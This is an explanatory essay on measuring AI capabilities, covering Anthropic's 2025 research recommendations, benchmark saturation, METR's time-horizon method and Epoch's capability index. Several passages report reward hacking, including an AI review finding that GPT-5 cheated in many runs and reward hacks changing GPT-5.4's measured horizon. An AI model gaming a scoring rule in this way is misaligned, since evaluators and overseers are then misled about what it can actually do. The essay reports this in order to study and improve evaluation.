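# Anthropic's 2025 call for better measurement of AI capabilities

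## What Anthropic's researchers asked for in 2025

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare AI models. Most well-known benchmarks are capability evaluations, which test what a model can do (answer a chemistry question, repair a piece of software) rather than what it tends to do, such as flatter its users. To make sense of a score, test-makers often establish a human baseline by giving people the same questions or tasks. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, has two. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reports on its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* page that experts with PhDs get 65% right, and skilled people without that expertise get 34% even with web access.

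As models improve, benchmarks become saturated. The best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better, and any remaining gap may come from faulty questions or luck.

In early 2025 the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. The list opens with the problem of measuring AI capabilities, in a section of four short paragraphs called "Evaluating capabilities". The team calls the list a "tasting menu" and compiled it by asking members to describe open problems they thought important. Many of the entries were directions in which the team wanted to see progress but had no capacity to invest, and the list was not a programme that Anthropic was running or funding. A year earlier, the safety organisation Apollo Research had made a similar complaint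 in *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), which argued that the field needed more rigorous methods before anyone could put much confidence in its results.

### The argument

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the section's reasoning goes like this:

1. To get through the transition to powerful AI, society needs an expert consensus, grounded in evidence, about the current and future effects of AI.
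2. Experts disagree widely about where AI is heading, and even about what current systems can do.
3. Many benchmarks, including difficult ones aimed at PhD-level knowledge, saturate quickly, so they give no "continuous, extrapolatable signal" of progress (the saturation premise).
4. The real-world impact of AI systems often lags behind what their scores would lead people to expect (the impact premise).
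5. The field therefore needs high-quality assessments that track real-world impact.

Saturation and a weak link to real-world impact are separate problems, and a harder exam fixes only saturation. If someone writes a thousand questions that no current model can answer, scores start near zero and the trend is visible again for a while. But it is a trend in answering exam questions, and if that was a poor guide to useful work before, it still is. Conversely, a test made of real office tasks may track impact well and still saturate once models can do all of them.

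Anthropic has since made the same distinction in biology. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the company's view that knowledge tests such as GPQA check facts but not practical research skill. Anthropic responded with BioMysteryBench, a set of 99 bioinformatics questions written by specialists. Its *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* says the aim is to find out whether models can support or produce "professional-level work".

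A score can also mislead when a model doesn't answer the questions. In 2023 Anthropic described running BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, on its own models. Some got a bias score of 0 this way, which looked like progress until a colleague asked whether they were answering at all.

The team instead wanted tests of three capabilities, with human baselines for each: conducting novel research, working with tools, and completing open-ended tasks autonomously. The section gives no reason for the baselines. A plausible reason is that comparing a result with human performance makes it meaningful outside the test. The evaluation nonprofit METR later made this kind of comparison in its 50% time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. The team made an exception to its open invitation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons capabilities, saying those tests belong in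 secured labs that coordinate with governments.

### The 2024 funding initiative

For more detail, the section refers to a July 2024 announcement, *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, in which Anthropic offered to fund outside organisations that would build evaluations. Its deadline had already passed. The announcement sets out three priorities. The highest was tests for the company's AI Safety Levels, the tiers in its Responsible Scaling Policy that determine how strictly it must secure a model with given capabilities. These tests covered cyberattacks, weapons, autonomous operation and similar dangers. The other two priorities were broader measures of advanced capability, above all in science, and tools that would make evaluations easier to build.

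The tools included uplift trials, which come close to measuring impact directly. In these trials, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without access to a model. Anthropic hoped to run them regularly with thousands of participants, and said finding enough motivated people was one of the bottlenecks.

The page also gives ten principles for a good evaluation. The test should be hard enough to measure expert-level behaviour, the model should not have seen it in training, and a comparison with human experts is often useful. The last principle is that a high score on a safety test should convince experts that the model could cause a major incident. Anthropic admitted that when models did score highly, experts usually concluded that the result was not enough to worry them. This is a narrower version of the impact premise, which the team stated in general form half a year later.

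The two documents differ in one respect. In 2024 Anthropic wanted to fund "tens of thousands" of new science questions and tasks that would challenge graduate students. Much of such a collection would be the kind of material that, according to the 2025 section, quickly stops being useful, though the 2024 list also asks for whole research projects and long tasks with many decisions.

The trade press saw a conflict of interest in a company paying for tests of its own products. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) opened by saying that Anthropic wanted to prove its models were the best in the business. BigDATAwire (2024) noted that Anthropic's claims about its newest model rested on internal tests, and considered this the main reason for the initiative. Zora Lin, a reporter for BTW, wrote that commercial interests might affect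 the projects' impartiality.

The worry is fair, but the motive these reports suggest fits only part of the programme. A high score on a test of cyberattack or weapons skill doesn't help sell a model, and under Anthropic's own policy it can trigger more expensive safeguards, so the temptation there would be to fund tests that models fail. Anthropic also kept some influence over the outcome, because it chose the proposals and offered its own experts to help refine them. The closest thing to a reply is Anthropic's argument, in a policy essay, that frontier systems "demand a third-party oversight and testing regime", which would go well beyond grants from one developer. More recently, Anthropic has said that it is giving a team from METR "employee-like access" to evaluate the safety of its systems. This makes evaluation more independent than a grant does, although Anthropic still decides who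 gets access.

### How quickly tests saturate

The older examples support the saturation premise well. MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, was for years the standard measure of a language model's knowledge, but scores levelled off near 90%. Researchers then built a harder version, MMLU-Pro. According to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, they ran eight models on every question, removed the 5,886 that most of the models got right, and added harder ones from elsewhere. This leaves room to improve on those eight models' scores, but later models use it up. In 2024 Anthropic called another benchmark, GPQA, a strong foundation with room for growth. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 was scoring 93% on its Diamond set, compared with the experts' baseline of 65%, with an older Claude model answering the questions it refused, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark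 Problems*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as "legacy" evaluations.

Humanity's Last Exam is a better test of the premise because the Center for AI Safety meant it to be the final academic exam of its kind. The center gathered questions from over 1,000 contributors and kept 2,500, intending that nobody could quickly look up the answers. When the exam came out in January 2025, the leading models got few of the questions right. By mid-2026, the best score on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 55.5%, on the 2,158 questions that need no images. In its model card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code.

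The exam was still separating models at those scores, so it wasn't saturated, and it gave a usable trend for well over a year, which is longer than the premise suggests. The trend broke when the exam was revised. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it in its composite index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, now scores 68%, with 78% on the reasoning half and 58% on the knowledge half. Because the questions differ, the 68% can't be read as a rise from 55.5%. Even if each new test works for a year or two, forecasters are left with short trends from different tests.

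Models have saturated some recent tests much faster. FrontierMath, which *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025) describes as a set of exceptionally difficult problems, dates only from late 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. It says that the model "saturates" both.

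How much room ARC-AGI-3 has left to measure improvement depends on the software used to run the model. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran Astra in two set-ups. With the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With software that also preserves the model's reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9%.

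*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a deliberately easy test, challenges the premise. It contains 544 prompts that most people can handle, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four, each built from one seed. A seed had to be simple to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts.

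The five best of the 18 models that the Google team tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. By the usual standard, the benchmark was already saturated when it came out. The researchers then gave credit only when a model was right consistently, across repeated attempts and closely related versions of the same task. Under this rule, the same five models averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

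Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). The choice of seeds matters too, because the team kept only prompts that some model had already gotten wrong. Still, saturation depends on the scoring rule as well as the questions, and a stricter rule can reveal room for improvement on a test that looks saturated, without adding harder questions.

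The stricter rule is also relevant to the impact premise. Kelly and colleagues argue that many automated workflows have no use for a model that is right only most of the time. Their evidence is indirect, though, because the exam consists of single questions, with no tools or long tasks, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which many jobs hardly need.

### Agreement, and teaching to the test

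The argument is that experts disagree, so better tests are needed. This depends on good measurements bringing the experts together, which might not happen, because people who accept every score can still disagree about which scores matter.

Test-makers already try to track AI's impact, but they disagree about whose work to count. OpenAI's GDPval draws its tasks from 44 occupations in nine major industries. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks that kind of spread is wrong. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where the best models pay for themselves. Their benchmark therefore covers chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and eight other fields, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at launch. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026),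 they and another colleague name GDPval among the tests that made the "mistake" of choosing fields by their share of the economy. More careful scoring won't settle this disagreement.

"Evaluating capabilities" does not address this objection. The best available answer is only that a dispute over how to weight known results is narrower than one over whether a model can do the work at all, and that a task with a sound human baseline is useful to both sides. A reader of the forum copy of Anthropic's post asked whether the staff's own heavy use of the models would show directly how much the models help. That might tell Anthropic a good deal, but a consensus has to include people outside the company, who would need more evidence than its employees' impressions.

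A published test's questions and answers can also spread across the web and into models' training data, so that scores come to reflect memory. In its 2024 principles, Anthropic warned that this happens "too often". Test-makers have mostly responded by keeping some material private. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60% of Artificial Analysis's index, and Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their prompts. When Claude Mythos Preview took *Humanity's Last Exam* with search tools, Anthropic blocked web pages known to discuss the exam, had a second model check every transcript for leaked answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

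Keeping test questions secret prevents memorisation, but it does not stop developers from training on thousands of similar tasks, which may raise the score faster than it raises any wider ability. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can only spot errors in questions they can read. Before Scale AI finalised the 2,500 questions of *Humanity's Last Exam* in April 2025, it offered outsiders bounties for spotting errors and removed the faulty questions they found.

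## Measuring capability by how long a task takes a person

Scores on different exams have no common unit, and percentage scores cannot go above 100. In March 2025, soon after Anthropic's list came out, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring models in human working time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

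The METR team shared the Anthropic researchers' complaints about benchmarks, and added that no scale covered models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1. A time horizon in minutes has no maximum, so the scale can be extended as long as people can build longer tasks. METR's chart became famous well outside the field. Even a hostile article, Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, cites a Google DeepMind engineer's remark that the chart gave many people their first reason to take AI seriously.

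### From tasks to a time horizon

METR first builds tasks for agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools so they can work through many steps. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result. The first suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and writing custom graphics-chip code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance.

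Next, METR times people on the tasks. Its contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and bonuses for finishing quickly. For the first paper, METR drew on more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which keeps one slow person from dominating the result. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR's researchers estimated the time for 21 of the original tasks that had no usable baseline.

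Kwa and colleagues then ran each agent about eight times per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its measurements, now gives the number as six.

Before calculating anything, METR checks the runs for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. Language models, keyword searches and manual checks flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

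How METR counts reward hacks can change the ranking of models. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.4 had a horizon of about 5.7 hours when METR counted them as failures and about 13 hours when it counted them as successes. Claude Opus 4.6 was at roughly 12 hours. Neither of GPT-5.4's figures quite measures what it can do, because counting hacks as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures treats it as unable to do tasks it might have done honestly.

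Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the formula gives 50%. Fitting the formula gives the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. Each task from a large family of similar tasks gets less weight in the fit.

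### A worked example

tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that METR originally put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. These two values determine the whole curve relating task length to the model's success rate.

- The gap between 25 and 137 minutes is log₂(137/25) ≈ 2.45 doublings.
- σ(x) equals 0.8 when x = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so β ≈ 1.39/2.45 ≈ 0.56 per doubling.
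- An eight-hour task is 480 minutes long, or log₂(480/137) ≈ 1.81 doublings beyond the horizon.
- The predicted success rate is therefore σ(−0.56 × 1.81) ≈ 26%.

The success rate falls fairly gradually as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%, so GPT-5 should still complete about a quarter of day-long tasks while failing one in five that take a person 25 minutes.

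### What the first paper found

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Since 2019 the horizon had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The earliest models scored nothing on tasks of more than a minute, so the team had written the seconds-long tasks to measure them. Without those tasks, models from 2023 onward gave a doubling time of 191 days, close to the overall figure.

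If the trend line continued, the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Progress has since been faster than that. In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated that the horizon had grown about sixfold over the previous nine months, which works out to a doubling every three and a half months. The paper also included a faster forecast, based on the 2024–2025 trend alone, with a good chance of a one-month horizon in 2027 or early 2028.

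Kwa and colleagues also compared their tasks with ordinary work. They listed 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a novel situation, a limited resource or a need for real-time coordination, and counted how many applied to each of the longer tasks. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on messier tasks than would be expected from their length alone, and each extra point lowered success rates by roughly 8%.

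However, models improved just as fast on the messier half of the tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves from early 2023. This is decent evidence that messiness lowers success rates without slowing their improvement, but the tasks did not include really messy work.

### Common misreadings

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The two are easy to confuse. In its article reporting GPT-5.4's result, gentic.news described the measure as how long a model can operate autonomously.

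An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a full day's work in every job, or in any particular share of jobs. The tasks are mostly software work with clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Horizons also vary widely by field. Kwa notes that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

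The 50% success rate is an average, and reliability varies widely between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model can do may therefore get much more than 50% reliability from it.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's individual runs, argues that the curve cannot show how the risk of failure changes during a task. The curve would slope down if agents accumulated errors as they worked, but it would also slope down if some two-hour tasks were too hard for the model from the first minute. Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate these explanations, given some assumptions about how difficulty varies.

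Kwa acknowledges that 50% reliability is too low for some work, which is worth automating only at 98% or more. But he estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, because a suite with 2% broken tasks would give every model a 99% horizon of zero.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using human reliability as the standard instead, and finds that the longest tasks on which models beat people have been doubling in length every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. The choice of threshold can therefore matter a lot. But METR's contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, according to Kwa, so their failure rate is an unreliable measure of what people can do.

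### Is time a good measure of difficulty?

Human time predicts difficulty well on METR's software tasks, even though a task can take long because it is tedious or go quickly because an expert knows the trick. In the first paper, the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in average success rates. But METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos, and on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly follow hours, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why it made no difference.

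Even within METR's own suite, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Their paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks using item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is from who gets it right. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data, and found that it is close to METR's straight line outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

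Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. The revision most affects GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

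Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability at these tasks, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may track ability at software tasks very well but be less accurate about the minutes on its axis, so I wouldn't treat their analysis as a refutation.

For very long tasks, length may stop being a useful measure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out that several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, but they can divide a month-long project quite well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she suggests that many such projects are really collections of tasks lasting a few weeks.

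If large projects can be split into shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work for others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has instead proposed measuring how long a large team would need.

### Newcomers, employees and practice

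METR's contractors start each task without an employee's knowledge of the code and its history. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues used five real issues from one of METR's own software projects. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the project's maintainers did. Three AI models did about as well on these issues as their horizons predicted when the contractors' time counted as the length of the task, but worse than predicted when the maintainers' time did.

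At those ratios, a two-hour task on METR's scale might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. Five issues are too few to rely on the exact numbers, but METR accepts the general point and recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. The objection means that a given horizon is worth less to an employer, but it doesn't affect the doubling time unless the ratio changes with the length of the task.

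Training on similar tasks is harder to deal with, because secrecy doesn't prevent it. Any task that a program can score can also be used for training. Kwa concedes that to avoid overestimating real-world performance altogether, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do. In *How to game the METR plot*, the LessWrong user shash42 adds that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range the best models of 2025 had reached, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company could raise its score by training on a handful of skills, perhaps without meaning to.

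One check for memorisation is to leave out the tasks that METR has published. Alexander Barry did this in a March 2026 note for METR (2026), and most models' 50% horizons moved by only 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, falling from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The results are good evidence against widespread memorisation, but they can't rule out training on similar private tasks.

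shash42 also argues that the steady doubling comes almost automatically from the logistic formula. This is mistaken. METR fits each model's curve without using its release date, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so nothing in the formula forces the horizons to grow exponentially over time.

### How errors in the human times affect the result

The formula treats each human time as exact, but Barry estimates that a single person's time can easily be off by a factor of three, and a researcher's estimate by a factor of four. ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people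 would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, a reported horizon of two hours could really be 52 minutes, or more than four and a half hours.

The trend survives because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the whole line moves up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error by a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or some eight months of progress at the original rate. Errors in the slope affect forecasts far more. Kwa and colleagues started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and calculated that halving it would delay the arrival of a one-month horizon by about seven months, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by almost five years.

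The fitted curve itself adds some error. Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With fewer odd failures on easy tasks, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope, but the evidence for this kind of error is weaker. Barry thinks METR has probably overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. ErnestScribbler raises a possible bias in the other direction. If more skilled people did the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should. The published data aren't enough to settle this, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for more.

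Even an accurate record of past progress would not settle the forecast. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's data. All four fit about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Results on longer tasks could distinguish between them, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

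## Why tests run out of room and what it costs to extend them

METR can only measure time horizons with tasks that someone has built, so its task suite has a maximum length. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has few failures on which to base the estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that this looks different from saturation on an exam, because a time horizon has no maximum and can keep rising while its confidence interval becomes too wide to be useful.

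Suppose the hardest tasks in a suite are 31 that each take a person 16 hours, and that success falls with task length as gradually as it did for GPT-5. By METR's formula, a model with a 60-hour horizon should pass about 23 of them, and a model with a 120-hour horizon about 26. Doubling the horizon adds only about three passes, and the count can easily vary by two or three through chance.

### A suite that was nearly full within weeks

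METR tried to address this problem early with Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged version of its task suite released on 29 January 2026. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also fixed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The extra tasks made the estimates tighter. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 21 hours with the old suite (4.4 times the estimate) to about 12 hours with the new one (2.3 times the estimate). But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the old suite. It used estimated times for the other 26, so the measurements were weakest at the task lengths that mattered most for the newest models.

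Changing the tasks also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly from the old ones in their mix of difficulty. The choice of tasks evidently affects the doubling time more than errors in the human times do, which ErnestScribbler found barely change it. The two suites share 155 tasks, so an entirely new suite might shift the trend further.

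Three weeks after the release, METR published its first result for Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 14.5 hours. In early March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, which is equivalent to about 16 months of progress at the 131-day doubling rate. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the original estimate to eight hours or to 20. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

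METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

A month later the suite could no longer set any upper limit. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The test scores weren't enough to establish this, so METR also relied on a little information from Anthropic and on having seen the model misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. METR said a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information from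 the developer.

### The price of longer tasks

The obvious way to extend a test is to build longer tasks and time people on them. Lee reports that METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. A good baseline needs more than one attempt, because people differ widely in speed and some fail. METR's newest tasks take up to 200 hours, and the 2,529 hours of human work behind its first paper would cover only about a dozen attempts at tasks that long.

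Recruitment and time may be bigger obstacles than money. A 200-hour task takes five weeks of full-time work, and Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to leave their jobs for that long. New models also come out while the work is going on. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

The cost of extending the tests grows as fast as the models' horizons. Doubling the length of the longest tasks doubles the cost of each attempt, but it keeps the suite useful only for as long as horizons take to double again. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, a suite that needs 200-hour tasks now will need 2,000-hour tasks a year later. That is roughly a person's working year, and one attempt would cost $100,000 at the minimum rate. METR's scale is based on human baselines, but at these lengths METR has to replace most of them with estimates or measure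 something else.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements to tasks of up to 200 hours. Few people were available to time on such tasks, so METR had to estimate how long they would take. The best models' horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

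A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. Small differences in d have large effects:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to go from a 40-hour to a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | about 52-fold | 4.3 months |
| 3.6 months | about 10-fold | 7.4 months |
| 4.9 months | about 5.5-fold | 10.1 months |

Over two years, the same interval allows growth of anywhere from 30-fold to more than 2,700-fold, a range too wide for most planning. Still, even the longest doubling time in the interval, 4.9 months, is much shorter than the seven months in METR's first paper.

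The update is weaker evidence that progress is still speeding up. In January, METR had already measured a doubling time of 89 days using models released since 2024, and 3.6 months is about 110 days. The new interval includes both figures, so a steady fast pace fits the data well.

The result also gives a rough check on expert forecasts. In January, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but she raised her guess to more than 100 hours after seeing the result for Opus 4.6. A working week falls between the two forecasts, although METR has changed the tasks since she made them. She had also predicted that her colleagues might struggle to write enough new tasks of the same kind to last the year.

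Longer programming tasks would still leave out work that no program can score. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

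For the evaluation-design task, Newsroom America quotes METR's rating of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Because this is METR's own wording, Faisal's report that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work goes too far, at least for this task. Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both findings can be true if a proposal can clear the bar by being competent, even when a researcher wouldn't want to carry it out.

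The way developers train models is one likely reason for their poor judgment. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success, works best when a computer can check the answer at once. It is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where good and bad choices may take months to tell apart. This fits the Anthropic team's premise that impact lags behind test scores, but the improvement over the past year suggests that poor judgment is not a fixed limit.

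Tests of judgment are also expensive because experts have to grade every answer. To establish a trend, the experts would have to apply the same standard every year, and there is no natural way to plot a rating such as "borderline above the bar" on an axis of human working time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

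A capability index avoids much of the cost by reusing results that already exist. The best-known one comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. No benchmark covers the whole range from weak to strong models, but neighbouring benchmarks overlap, and the models that have taken both connect them. Epoch's formula has nearly the same shape as METR's:

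score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Because σ is the same function as before, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once.

An example with two benchmarks shows how the linking works. Both have α = 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0.

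- Model A scores 50% on the easier benchmark, so its capability is 0.
- Model B scores 88% on the easier benchmark, so its capability is 2.
- Model B scores only 12% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4.
- Model C scores 50% on the harder benchmark, so its capability is 4.

Models A and C now have comparable scores, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. The trend can therefore continue after a benchmark saturates if enough models are tested on both the old benchmark and its replacement. Testing models on both versions of *Humanity's Last Exam* could also make scores comparable across Artificial Analysis's switch to the new version.

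METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores. Epoch's index is cheap because nobody has to pay a programmer for five weeks, but its scores aren't tied to human work. A manager can understand a 12-hour horizon, but would have to compare an index score of 4 with something outside the index to interpret it. The index's zero point is also arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every model's capability (C) and every benchmark's difficulty (D) leaves all the predictions unchanged.

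The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a deeper difficulty. It argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does, so an extra point on an index may represent a larger improvement at one part of the scale than at another. We can still say that one model is ahead of another, because that depends only on the order of their scores. It is harder to show that progress has accelerated, because a steeper line may only mean that points near the top of the scale are easier to gain.

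An index also misses whatever its benchmarks don't measure. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where computers can easily check answers. Epoch found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but had too little early data to rule it out. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check.

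Some forecasters convert index scores back into time horizons, which restores a meaningful unit but adds another source of error. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% reliability, these horizons are more than 30 times longer than those OpenAI and Google have recorded for their own agents at work.

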